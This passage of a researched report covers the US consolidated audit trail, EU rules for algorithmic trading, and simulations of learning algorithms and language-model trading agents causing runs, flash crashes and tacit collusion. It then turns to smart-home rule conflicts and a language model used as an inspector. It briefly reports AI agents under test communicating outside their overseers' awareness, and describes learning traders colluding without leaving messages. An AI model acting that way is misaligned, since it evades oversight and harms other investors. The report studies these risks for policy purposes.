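The SEC estimated in 2016 that the trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some of the requirements, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the overruns on flaws in the trail's funding and governance. SIFMA represents brokers, who have to pay part of the cost.

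Volume accounts for much of the increase. The 2016 plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. The 2025 budget was between four and five times the estimate, but if these counts are comparable, the system handled more than ten times as many records, so each one cost less than half of what the SEC had expected. The lower cost per record doesn't show whether regulators need them all. Quotes for options, which market makers' programs revise constantly, make up a growing share of the records. The median number of these quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

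The dispute over who should pay has gone to court twice. A federal appeals court threw out one funding scheme in 2025. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) put a new one in place on 16 March 2026, and opponents challenged it eight days later.

Privacy was the other main complaint. The original plan would have put investors' social security numbers, names and addresses in the same system as their trades. In 2020 the SEC excused firms from reporting social security numbers, and in February 2025 it excused them from reporting US investors' names and addresses. A change to the plan in January 2026 removed the requirement permanently and allowed the exchanges to delete what they had already collected. A regulator who wants to identify an investor must now ask the broker. This probably makes little difference to explaining a crash, since the system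 still records the pattern of each customer's orders. Opponents can still object that the trail tracks every investor by code, and a lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require it.

FINRA (2026), the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, defends the audit trail as essential to overseeing the market. FINRA isn't neutral, because its subsidiary runs the system, but the SEC reached a similar conclusion. According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC proposed on 20 November 2026 to keep the trail and take it over from the 29 exchanges and other bodies that own it. Firms would report substantially the same information as now. Congress would fund the trail, and the SEC would recover the money through fees that brokers and their customers would probably end up paying.

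According to the SEC (2026), earlier changes had cut projected annual costs by over $100 million. The proposal is open for public comment and is not yet a rule. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) expected the transition to last until late 2027.

### Who can check the analysis

Under the proposal, only authorised regulatory staff could use the trail's data, and only for regulatory purposes. This protects investors and trading firms but requires outsiders to take the regulators' analysis on trust.

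The futures regulator's records have the same problem. The CFTC let outside economists work with its confidential data for a time, which allowed Kirilenko and colleagues to sort 15,422 accounts by behaviour. The first version of their study dates from October 2010. In 2014, Kirilenko wrote in testimony to the Senate Agriculture Committee that the CFTC had authorised the study's release on 21 February that year, after a lengthy review.

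By then the CFTC had ended the outside research programme. Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticises high-frequency trading, quoted a Bloomberg report that the agency's reasons included problems with how it had brought in academics and with their access to its systems. Themis suspected that Kirilenko's research had come too close to exposing questionable behaviour by some firms. The official reasons are plausible, since the data contained the trading records of firms that had a right to confidentiality.

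Whatever the reason, this is a serious problem for the science, because researchers without access to the data cannot check the results. With access, a second team could have tested some of the study's choices, such as ending the list of HFT firms at the sixteenth account, and tried another way of measuring whether those firms changed their behaviour during the fall. An agency might allow such checks without publishing any data by running another team's code on its own computers and releasing only the totals.

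The same difficulty arises when regulators use private data to justify new rules. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* calls the SEC's use of the audit trail in major rulemakings "very problematic". SIFMA has its members' interests in mind, but people who must obey a rule can fairly ask to check the calculations behind it.

Even complete and open records of orders would not include the rules that trading programs follow. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* describes the work of Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who pointed out that analysts don't have the specifications of the automated traders. If the records show that a program sold at 2:44, a researcher may be able to infer the rule it followed, but several different rules could have produced the same sale.

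### Labelling and inspecting the programs

EU law supplies some of the missing information by requiring a firm's records to identify which person or algorithm made each trading decision and which carried it out. An investigator might find that program 17 decided to sell a share and program 4 chose the exchange and the time. The investigator could then ask the firm for the code or settings of both programs.

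The usefulness of the labels depends on what each firm counts as one program. ESMA warns that, without a common definition, some firms may treat activity in many markets as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. Either way, a supervisor may struggle to connect disorderly trading with a particular strategy, especially when a firm runs several programs at once. ESMA now defines a strategy by its objective, such as market making or arbitrage, and says each strategy must produce trading behaviour that a supervisor can observe and tell apart from the rest.

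The European Commission originally wanted regulators to know much more in advance. Its 2011 draft of MiFID II would have required every firm to send its regulator a description of its trading strategies at least once a year. The computer scientist Dave Cliff assessed this plan for Foresight, a British government project, in *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems* (2011). He thought the plan as it stood would be ineffective, unworkable or both.

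Cliff first raised practical difficulties. The draft did not specify how much detail a description needed or what a regulator would do with it. A short summary might leave out the line of code that matters, while a full one would need a large expert staff to read it. A yearly description could be out of date within days, and constant updates would add to the burden. Cliff estimated that doing the job properly would cost several hundred million euros per country to set up, and a billion euros or more a year across the EU. These are one expert's estimates for a system that nobody had built, so they are useful mainly as an indication of scale.

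Cliff worried most about unforeseen interactions between programs whose owners all meant well. As with Humphreys's simulations, reading every program would not show how they behave together. This is a stronger objection to inspection than its cost, because it would apply even if inspection were free. Inspection should be better at finding faults inside one firm. Someone reading Knight's router code with the right question in mind might have noticed that Power Peg no longer counted its trades.

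The final law dropped the compulsory yearly submission. Regulators can instead ask for a description, and firms must assess their own algorithms and controls every year. This is a sensible compromise if firms assess themselves honestly and regulators ask often enough. The FCA found that some firms' assessments omitted parts of the rules, though the quality had improved since its previous review in 2018.

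Martins Pereira (2020), in the Oxford law thesis *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, praises the regime's structure and thinks it deals effectively with many of the risks, but objects to three of its assumptions. The first is that simple execution algorithms are less risky than other programs, which leads the law to exclude some of them. The second is that algorithms have meaningfully increased the risk of market manipulation. The third is that HFT can be treated as one activity, even though its strategies have very different effects. She would replace the HFT category with rules for all firms that trade with their own money and have direct access to a market.

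The cases support her view of execution algorithms. The selling program of 2010 followed a very simple rule, and Knight lost its money through a router meant only to carry out customers' orders. Her view of HFT also fits the evidence from the Treasury market in 2014, where some fast programs sold to eager buyers while others bought ahead of the rise. The cases provide less evidence about manipulation, since Navinder Sarao's spoofing shows only that people can use automated orders to deceive other traders, which they also did before they had computers.

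ESMA has since answered part of the first criticism by interpreting the definition broadly. A program that only chooses an exchange for an order is still exempt. But one that splits orders, changes their price or decides their timing counts as algorithmic trading, even if a person approves each order before it goes out. ESMA also expects firms that use no algorithms at all to have checks against mistaken orders. This partly closes the gap that Martins Pereira identified, but the law has not changed, and a later court or regulator could read the definition more narrowly.

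Programs that learn from data make all of these duties harder to meet. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions artificial intelligence, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class its use in algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. ESMA therefore relies on the existing duty of compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. It concludes from this duty that the algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. Some firms in the FCA's review had trouble meeting the duty with the programs they already used.

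## Experiments with learning algorithms and language-model traders

A trading program is harder for a firm to explain if it learned its own rules from data or relies on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. Either kind can act as an AI agent, carrying out a series of steps, such as reading the news and placing orders, without a person approving each one. Most evidence about how large numbers of these agents would behave in a market comes from simulations.

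### How widely firms use them

In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech given in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she thought this could change quickly. The Bank and the FCA published a survey of financial firms on 26 October, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents don't represent the whole sector, and the figure doesn't show how many firms let agents trade.

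Private investors may be adopting trading agents faster. The online broker Robinhood reported that it had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

Some published figures are far higher. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, attribute 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets to trading based on machine learning. But Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, give 60 to 80 per cent for algorithmic trading of every kind, citing research from 2011 and 2014. The machine-learning figure probably includes many ordinary execution and HFT programs, because the two ranges are so similar.

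In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

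### Runs on a simulated fund

In an article the European Central Bank published in May 2026, Anand and colleagues had AI agents play a game about a mutual fund. Each agent owns shares in the fund and decides whether to redeem them for cash. Redeeming pays a small but certain amount. Keeping the shares pays more if the fund survives, but may pay nothing if it defaults. The outcome depends on the state of the economy and how many other investors redeem.

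| Economic conditions | What happens to the fund | Best choice for an investor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fails whatever investors do | Redeem |
| Intermediate | Survives only if enough investors stay | The same as everyone else |
| Strong | Survives even if everyone redeems | Stay |

Some of the agents used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. In its simplest form, it updates the estimate after each result:

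new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single result changes the program's estimate. In an invented example, redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 if the fund survives and nothing if it defaults, which happens one time in five. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.2 on average, and a well-trained program's estimate would be close to that. If α is 0.2, one default cuts the estimate from 1.2 to 0.96, and the program switches to redeeming. It then learns nothing more about staying unless it experiments, which programs of this kind usually do less as training goes on.

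Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Anand and colleagues think it explains their most striking result, that all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the economy was strong and so coordinated on an outcome that was bad for all of them.

The language models read a description of the game and produced written reasoning and a decision, rather than learning from payoffs. They never redeemed when the economy was strong, but in intermediate conditions some redeemed and others stayed, even though the models and their instructions were identical. The researchers used another language model to classify the written reasoning and found that the agents had formed different expectations of what other investors would do. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how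 it reached its decision, but this explanation fits the theory, because either outcome is possible in this range and the instructions gave no reason to expect one over the other.

When each language-model agent received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the agents' expectations converged and they tended to make the same choice. This made them more predictable but would not necessarily make the fund safer, since they could all choose to redeem. The extra information made no difference to the Q-learning agents.

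### Collusion without messages

Learning programs can also coordinate in ways that benefit them at others' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that learning traders could reach collusive outcomes without communicating. Anand and colleagues describe this collusion as a "win-win" for the programs, in contrast to the fund game, where everyone lost.

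Traders can gain by holding back. In an invented example, two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 333 | $106.67 | $1,111 |
| Both hold back | 250 | $105.00 | $1,250 |
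| Only one holds back | 250 and 375 | $106.25 | $938 and $1,406 |

Both traders earn more if they both limit their buying, but either could earn even more by buying more while the other does not. Human traders might secretly agree to limit their buying, which could leave evidence. Programs that trade with each other repeatedly could also end up limiting their buying if one program's buying more tends to lead the other to buy more, or if they stop experimenting once they find something profitable. The price then stays further from the share's true value, so other investors learn less from it.

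The Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) covers a related experiment that Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, described at a conference in May 2026. He and his colleagues let algorithms set prices for an asset, and the algorithms tended to stop learning before they reached the most competitive prices. The researchers could easily describe what the algorithms did but found it very difficult to predict or explain, even though they had set up the experiment themselves and could rerun it.

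Collusion of this kind leaves no messages for a regulator to find. Messages between agents can also go unnoticed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation communicated with one another, and the company did not realise it at the time.

### Language models in a falling market

Wang and Saxena studied whether language models would make a crash worse. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash what they would do with 300 shares. The situations differed in how far the price had moved over five minutes, whether the shares had already lost 3 per cent since the agent bought them, and whether there was a bad headline. Each model answered nine times for each combination.

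With no headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 per cent and the shares were already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

The researchers then built a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100 a share. Simulated agents made a decision every four minutes, buying or selling as often as the real models had in similar situations. Other simulated traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100. In one set of runs, a seller with no bad intentions sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

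The seller sells 200 shares a second, so the price should fall until the other traders buy 200 a second, which should happen at about $97.50. In the simulation without agents, the price fell by 2.6 per cent. Wang and Saxena count a fall of 5 per cent as a flash crash, which would require sales of about 400 shares a second. If 160 agents each sold 300 shares during the same four minutes, they would supply the extra 200.

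Because not every agent sells, it took somewhat more agents to cause a crash in the simulations. Flash crashes occurred in 32 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94 per cent with 300. Gemini agents caused one in 58 per cent of runs with 600 agents and 92 per cent with 800. Luna agents never caused one. In another set of runs, a faster and larger sale lowered the price by 9.2 per cent without any agents, about as much as in the crash of 6 May 2010. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3 per cent.

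The results for Gemini are fragile because it seldom sold in response to price alone. When Wang and Saxena resampled each set of nine answers and reran the market, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents caused a crash ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. For 300 DeepSeek agents, the range was 40 to 100 per cent.

### Theories of faster crises

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble. In its model, investors must decide whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. An investor who has no idea how many others will run thinks the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ, so the expected payoff from staying is bθ − c. Investors therefore run when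 θ is below c/b.

Now suppose that AI investors always get out when they try, while humans are slower and succeed only with probability p. If AI investors make up a share μ of the total, the threshold is

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with only human investors, 0.3 when half are AI and 0.4 when all are. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would be safe only in the first case. The threshold is lower with human investors because a slow investor's failed attempt takes no money out. The formula is not specific to AI, though. A phone app that let people withdraw money faster would have the same effect.

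Danielsson and Uthemann describe two other mechanisms. With more accurate information, nearly all investors stay until conditions cross the threshold, and then nearly all run. Shared data and similar models also make it easier for AI investors to act together. Overall, they predict that AI will make ordinary days calmer but crises faster and more severe.

The fund game supports only part of this. The language models disagreed in intermediate conditions even though they shared all their information, yet they acted together when each had information of its own. Shared information may therefore synchronise agents mainly when it clearly favours one decision, as a sharp fall did for DeepSeek.

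Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is also concerned about agents acting together. In *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, he thinks many AI systems responding at once to the same news may come to cause more flash crashes than faulty code does. He reports IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones. In a speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) worries that fast automated trading will spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective.

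In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI creates a more fundamental problem than speed. He calls it "asymmetric understanding", in which AI agents can model how people reason but people can't do the same for the agents. Markets have always had asymmetric information, in which one side knows facts that the other doesn't, and disclosure and monitoring can reduce it. Disclosure helps less with asymmetric understanding, because a regulator could have every record and still not know how the agents would respond to a new policy. Brunnermeier expects prices to become harder to interpret and traders who correct mispricing to stabilise markets less.

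This describes the opacity in Foucault's experiment well. But Brunnermeier's slides contain no test of whether current agents understand central banks better than central banks understand them, and the agents in these experiments don't look especially shrewd. DeepSeek's agents sold near the bottom of a crash they had helped to cause. In the larger crash, with 400 of these agents, their owners ended up 6.9 per cent worse off than if they had held their shares.

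Using data on the holdings of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024, Meng and Chen estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. They use the same kind of formula as Garcia Seuma did for forced liquidations, 1/(1 − r), and put r, the strength of the feedback, at between 0.15 and 0.35. As evidence that AI users err together, they report that differences between AI users' returns hardly changed in times of stress, while differences between other managers' returns grew by 41 per cent. They acknowledge that they had only quarterly data and few crises. They also inferred how many managers used AI partly from how similar holdings had become, but holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of a few large companies.

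### How far simulated markets resemble real ones

In Wang and Saxena's market, each agent sells its whole position in a single order, which makes a crash more likely than in a real market. When agents split their sales into four smaller orders, the larger crash deepened from 9.2 to only 11.2 per cent, instead of to 17.3 per cent. The simulated buyers, however, make a crash less likely because they know the share's true value and never leave, whereas buyers have left in almost every real flash crash.

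The market is also small. Selling $12 million of shares lowers the price by 2.6 per cent, as it might for a thinly traded company. With twice as many buyers, the same sale lowered the price by only 2.2 per cent, even with 400 DeepSeek agents. Agents could therefore turn a modest sale into a crash only if they were numerous relative to the market and many of them owned the same share.

In another simplification, the agents followed a table of the models' earlier answers. The researchers checked the results by letting Luna make live decisions, but only after a fake headline. They did not run this check for DeepSeek or Gemini in a market falling for other reasons, so it is unknown whether those models would behave differently after watching a fall develop.

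Weak testing is common in this field. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that followed an AI system's trades through to a result, and only 47 explicitly accounted for trading costs. The omission matters more for claims about profits than for claims about crashes, but it suggests caution in applying any of these results to real money.

Other simulations have produced different results. The investor Paul Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed conference that, in one of his models, a market became synchronised and went through repeated crises once AI made up about 6 per cent of it. In another, language models were given disguised versions of seven historical crises, and they underreacted to serious trouble and overreacted to trivial events. Underreacting would make models less likely to join a panic, but might also lead them to take too much risk beforehand. Kedrosky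 called this work purely experimental, and he gave too little detail in his talk to judge the 6 per cent figure.

### Variety among models

Using different models helped to some extent in Wang and Saxena's market, as one would expect if the danger comes from agents behaving alike. With 400 agents divided equally among the three models, the larger crash reached 12.8 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for DeepSeek alone. The crash was smaller mainly because a third of the agents now followed Luna, which doesn't sell on price. A mixture of three models that all sold on price would presumably have helped much less.

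Giving the agents different personalities had mixed results. The researchers told some to act as momentum traders, who follow the price, and others to act as long-term savers, retirees, day traders or bargain hunters. This reduced the larger crash with DeepSeek to 14.1 per cent. But with 400 Luna agents, the smaller sale, which had never caused a flash crash before, caused one in every run, because the momentum traders sold as the price fell.

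Models from different companies may also be less independent than they seem. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, with correlation ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that n are worth is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A result of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, even a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The forecasters all had similar training, so the correlation may be lower in a real market. Another study that Wang and Saxena cite found that more capable models act more alike.

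### Whether people herd as much

Adrian acknowledges that people herded long before AI, and he thinks well-governed AI might eventually make decisions more diverse. The experiments provide little evidence on whether AI herding is worse than human herding. Wang and Saxena compared a market containing 400 agents with the same market without them. They did not compare it with a market containing 400 human investors who owned the same shares, some of whom would also have panicked.

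Human investors would probably behave differently. Economists have long found that private investors tend to hold on to shares that have lost money, whereas DeepSeek did the opposite. People also react at different times. When Wang and Saxena gave each DeepSeek agent its own schedule, with decisions every one to ten minutes, the larger crash was 13.3 per cent deep, about halfway between the results with a common schedule and without agents. When all the agents decided every minute, the fall reached 35.9 per cent. Timing may therefore matter as much as the similarity of the decisions, and human investors who check their accounts once a day would add much less to a crash that lasts a few minutes.

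A fair test would put people and language models in the same market with the same information and money at stake. Until somebody does this, the evidence supports the claim that some AI agents can herd dangerously, but not the claim that they herd more than the people they would replace.

### Market-wide kill switches and other proposals

Breeden suggested that markets might need a control, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing kill switches stop one firm's programs, and existing trading halts respond to prices regardless of who is trading.

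Wang and Saxena's results give some idea of which controls might work. The table shows the average fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US price bands and pauses | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents stop trading after a 3 per cent loss | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents' new orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 2.6% | 9.2% |
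| No agents in the market | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze completely removed the agents' effect without anyone having to understand their decisions. A simple rule outside the language model applies it, so it takes effect without waiting for the model to respond. However, the freeze works in this market because the agents are mostly sellers and everyone else can still buy. If AI agents supplied much of the buying in a real market, freezing them would empty the order book, much as the departure of market makers did in earlier crashes. The freeze also caused false alarms, stopping 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour in calm conditions.

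A badly designed loss limit can also do harm. When Wang and Saxena made agents sell their shares after a 3 per cent loss, instead of just stopping them, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed other agents past their limits, as in a liquidation cascade.

Few designs include such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems based on language models and found none that described a way to stop trading without consulting the model. The systems are research prototypes, and a firm that used one would still have to follow existing rules on order limits and kill switches. But Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked either kill switches or procedures for reporting failures in their AI models.

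Danielsson and Uthemann propose that financial authorities build their own AI systems and link them directly to those of private firms. A regulator could then query firms' systems about how they would respond to an intervention, add up the responses, and query them again. They also want central banks to commit in advance to lending automatically in a crisis, because officials may be too slow. The commitment would also give AI traders less incentive to run, since they could factor in central bank support after a market fall of a certain size.

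Brunnermeier expects AI traders to learn how to engineer situations that maximise their bailouts. This would be a weakness in the plan, because traders that knew what triggered an intervention could try to set it off. He prefers blunt, robust rules to fine-tuning because he expects AI traders to outsmart regulators. He also warns of a "kill switch illusion", presumably because a financial system that depends on AI can't simply turn it off.

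Central banks have started running simulations themselves. After MPs accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen, the Bank replied that it was already testing the risks and would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the BIS announced a joint project with the Bank and Germany's Bundesbank in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). A BIS poster, also titled *Project Logos*, lists plans to compare the models with agents that follow simple rules, identify what makes their behaviour correlated, and test interventions. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

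The comparison with rule-based agents should help to show whether language models add a new risk or repeat an old one. Testing would be even more useful if firms let the central banks test the agents they actually use, because Luna did not react to falling prices until a small change in its instructions led it to make a crash worse.

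## Connected home devices and the cloud they depend on

The heater and window described earlier only wasted heat, but a similar pair of rules can leave a house open to burglars. Suppose an owner sets a heater to come on at 5 p.m., an hour before she usually gets home. An app from another company opens the living-room window when the room reaches 25 degrees. The room starts at 17 degrees and warms by 3 degrees an hour, so it is usually 20 degrees when she arrives and turns the heater down. One evening she is delayed until 10. The room reaches 25 degrees at 7:40, the window opens, and it stays open in an empty house for two hours and 20 minutes.

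Neither rule mentions the other's device, and both had worked for months because she was always there to turn the heater down. Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, use the same two devices to show how someone who gained control of a heater could open a window. They suggest having the window open only if a sensor detects somebody at home.

### Links through software and links through the room

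*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes software interactions from physical ones. In its software example, one app turns on the lights when there is smoke, and another locks the door when the lights come on. Both apps name the lights in their code, so anyone who reads the two together can see that a fire would lock the door. A physical interaction passes through something like heat or movement. To find a physical interaction between a heater and a window, a reader also has to know that the heater warms the room where the window's sensor is.

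*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a flat with three rules. One runs a robot vacuum cleaner every day, one records that somebody is present when a sensor in the entrance hall detects movement, and one unlocks the front door in the daytime when somebody is present. If the vacuum passes the sensor in the daytime, the door unlocks even though the flat is empty. Ding and Hu's remedy therefore works only if the sensor can tell a person from a vacuum cleaner. Detecting the owner's phone would be safer, but it would fail if she left the phone at home.

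Sometimes devices are linked only by a power cable. Marghalani and colleagues imagine a rule that saves energy by switching off a plug at night, which also cuts power to the security camera plugged into it. The rules contain no information about what is plugged in where.

One automation rule in a smart home can interfere with another rule's trigger, condition or action, according to *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018). It can set off the other rule's trigger, for example by turning on a heater. It can change whether the other rule's condition holds, for example by switching the home from "away" to "at home", which disables a burglar alarm. It can also undo the other rule's action, as when one rule turns a light on and another turns it off.

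### Unsafe combinations in real apps

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) checked 65 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's system for connecting home devices. The software turns an app's code into a list of possible states, such as "leak detected, valve open", and the events that lead from one to another. A program called a model checker then looks for a sequence of events that breaks any of 35 safety requirements, such as keeping the door locked whenever the user is out.

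Nine of the apps (14 per cent) broke at least one requirement on their own. All nine were among the 30 that users had shared on a forum, not the 35 that Samsung had reviewed. Celik and colleagues also examined 28 groups of apps that someone might install together, and found problems in three. In their example, one app opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers when there is a fire, and another closes the valve when a sensor detects a leak. In a fire, water from the sprinklers would trigger the leak sensor, and the second app would turn the sprinklers off.

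Some apparent faults were deliberate. When Celik and colleagues asked on the SmartThings forum about the nine apps, eight people replied. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor detected no water, and a user said this told him when to water his trees at Christmas. Another switched lights on and off in an empty house, which could make it look occupied. The owner has to judge whether a requirement suits the house, because a checker can only find behaviour that breaks it.

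Ding and Hu studied physical links between official SmartThings apps, and could analyse 135 of the 185 they started with. Their software used each app's code and written description to identify what the app measured and changed, then linked apps through shared quantities such as temperature, smoke and movement. It found 162 different chains of two apps and flagged 48 as risky because they were unlike anything a single official app did. The researchers confirmed 37 of these by hand. Celik and colleagues had found no official app that was unsafe on its own, so reviewing apps one at a time would probably miss most of these chains.

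These chains are hypothetical, however. The one with the highest risk score requires a heater to produce enough smoke to set off an alarm, which then causes windows to open and doors to unlock. The owner would need both apps, with the right devices connected.

In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Wang, Datta and colleagues examined a much larger collection of rules, 315,393 "applets" shared on the web service IFTTT ("if this, then that"). They couldn't read the code of the services behind the applets, so they trained a program to guess from written descriptions whether one applet's action could trigger another. Their preferred version missed about 9 per cent of the real links.

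The researchers also had no data on which applets people used together, so they created artificial households, choosing popular applets more often. About 66 per cent of these households had at least one problem. The most common was duplication, where two rules do the same thing, which is often harmless but not if the action is to inject medicine. The researchers also looked at people who had published applets, assuming that they ran all the applets they had published. About one in five of those with at least ten applets would have had a problem other than duplication.

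One applet phoned the user whenever a calendar received an appointment, and another added an appointment whenever the user missed a call. A user who missed the first call would get endless calls and a calendar full of pointless appointments. This loop would be obvious from reading the two rules, but the longest loop involved nine rules in a set of 30.

| Study | What it examined | Share with a problem |
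|---|---|---|
| Celik and colleagues | 65 apps, one at a time | 14% |
| Celik and colleagues | 28 groups of apps | 11% |
| Ding and Hu | 162 possible chains between official apps | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Artificial households using IFTTT | 66%, with duplication the most common problem |

None of these figures measures the share of real homes at risk, and they can't be compared because each study counted something different. They do show that researchers could easily find unsafe combinations of apps that anyone could install. The software has changed a lot since 2019, but the underlying problem remains because any company's heater still warms the room.

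### Why nobody can check every combination

A home with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Some problems arise only with three or more rules, as in the vacuum cleaner example, and there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible sets of two or more rules.

| Rules in the home | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
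| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | About 1.1 trillion |

The IFTTT applets that Wang and colleagues collected form nearly 50 billion pairs. A company that wanted to guarantee the safety of every combination could check the pairs in about 14 hours at a million checks a second. Checking every set of three at the same rate would take more than 160 years, and new applets published during that time would add more combinations to check.

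The number of possible states also multiplies with each added device. Twenty devices that can each be on or off have just over a million possible combinations (2²⁰). Adding three thermostats with 30 settings each raises this to 28 billion. Celik and colleagues reduce the number by grouping values that have the same effect under the rules. If a rule depends only on whether the temperature is above or below 25 degrees, the checker needs two values for that thermostat instead of 30. Doing this for all three thermostats reduces the total to about 8 million.

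Checking one household is therefore much easier than checking a whole app store. The checker needs to consider only the rules and devices in that house, and can run all the rules together in a single model instead of testing each set separately. Model checkers can sometimes handle more than 10²⁰ states by storing them compactly. Celik and colleagues' software took about 17 seconds to build the model of an app with 180 states on an ordinary laptop.

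The result is only as good as the description of the house, which has to include which room each sensor is in and what each plug powers. A model that treats temperature as either high or low can't predict whether the heater will reach 25 degrees on a cold evening. The owner also has to repeat the check after adding a rule, moving a device or receiving a software update.

### Language models as inspectors

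Marghalani and colleagues tested whether a language model could check rules for conflicts. They distributed 203 rules from public sources among 70 simulated flats. By their own count, 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict, affecting 39 flats. This rate is high for flats with an average of three rules each, and probably reflects how they built the test more than how people live.

When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 read only the text of the rules, it identified 42 of the 88 (48 per cent). With a map of the home showing where devices were and what they affected, it identified 70 (80 per cent). With the map, it also wrongly flagged 20 of the 115 harmless rules, compared with 14 without it.

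Marghalani and colleagues conclude that the map matters far more than the wording of the instructions. But when they added three examples of conflicts to the instructions, the model found 62 of the 88 conflicts (70 per cent) without a map. Part of the difficulty was apparently that the original instructions didn't make clear what counted as a conflict. With the map but no examples, the model found 34 of the 38 conflicts in which two rules gave the same device contradictory commands, but only 16 of the 31 that pass through the environment, such as the one between the heater and the window.

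The first version of the system tried to retrieve everything about a flat in one database query. Even at this small scale, the query repeatedly timed out because there were too many paths to follow. The researchers solved this by splitting it into two narrower queries.

The system explains each conflict by tracing the path from one device to the next, and it changes a rule only after the user approves. The user can check the explanation by watching whether the vacuum really passes the sensor.

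### Language models that run the home

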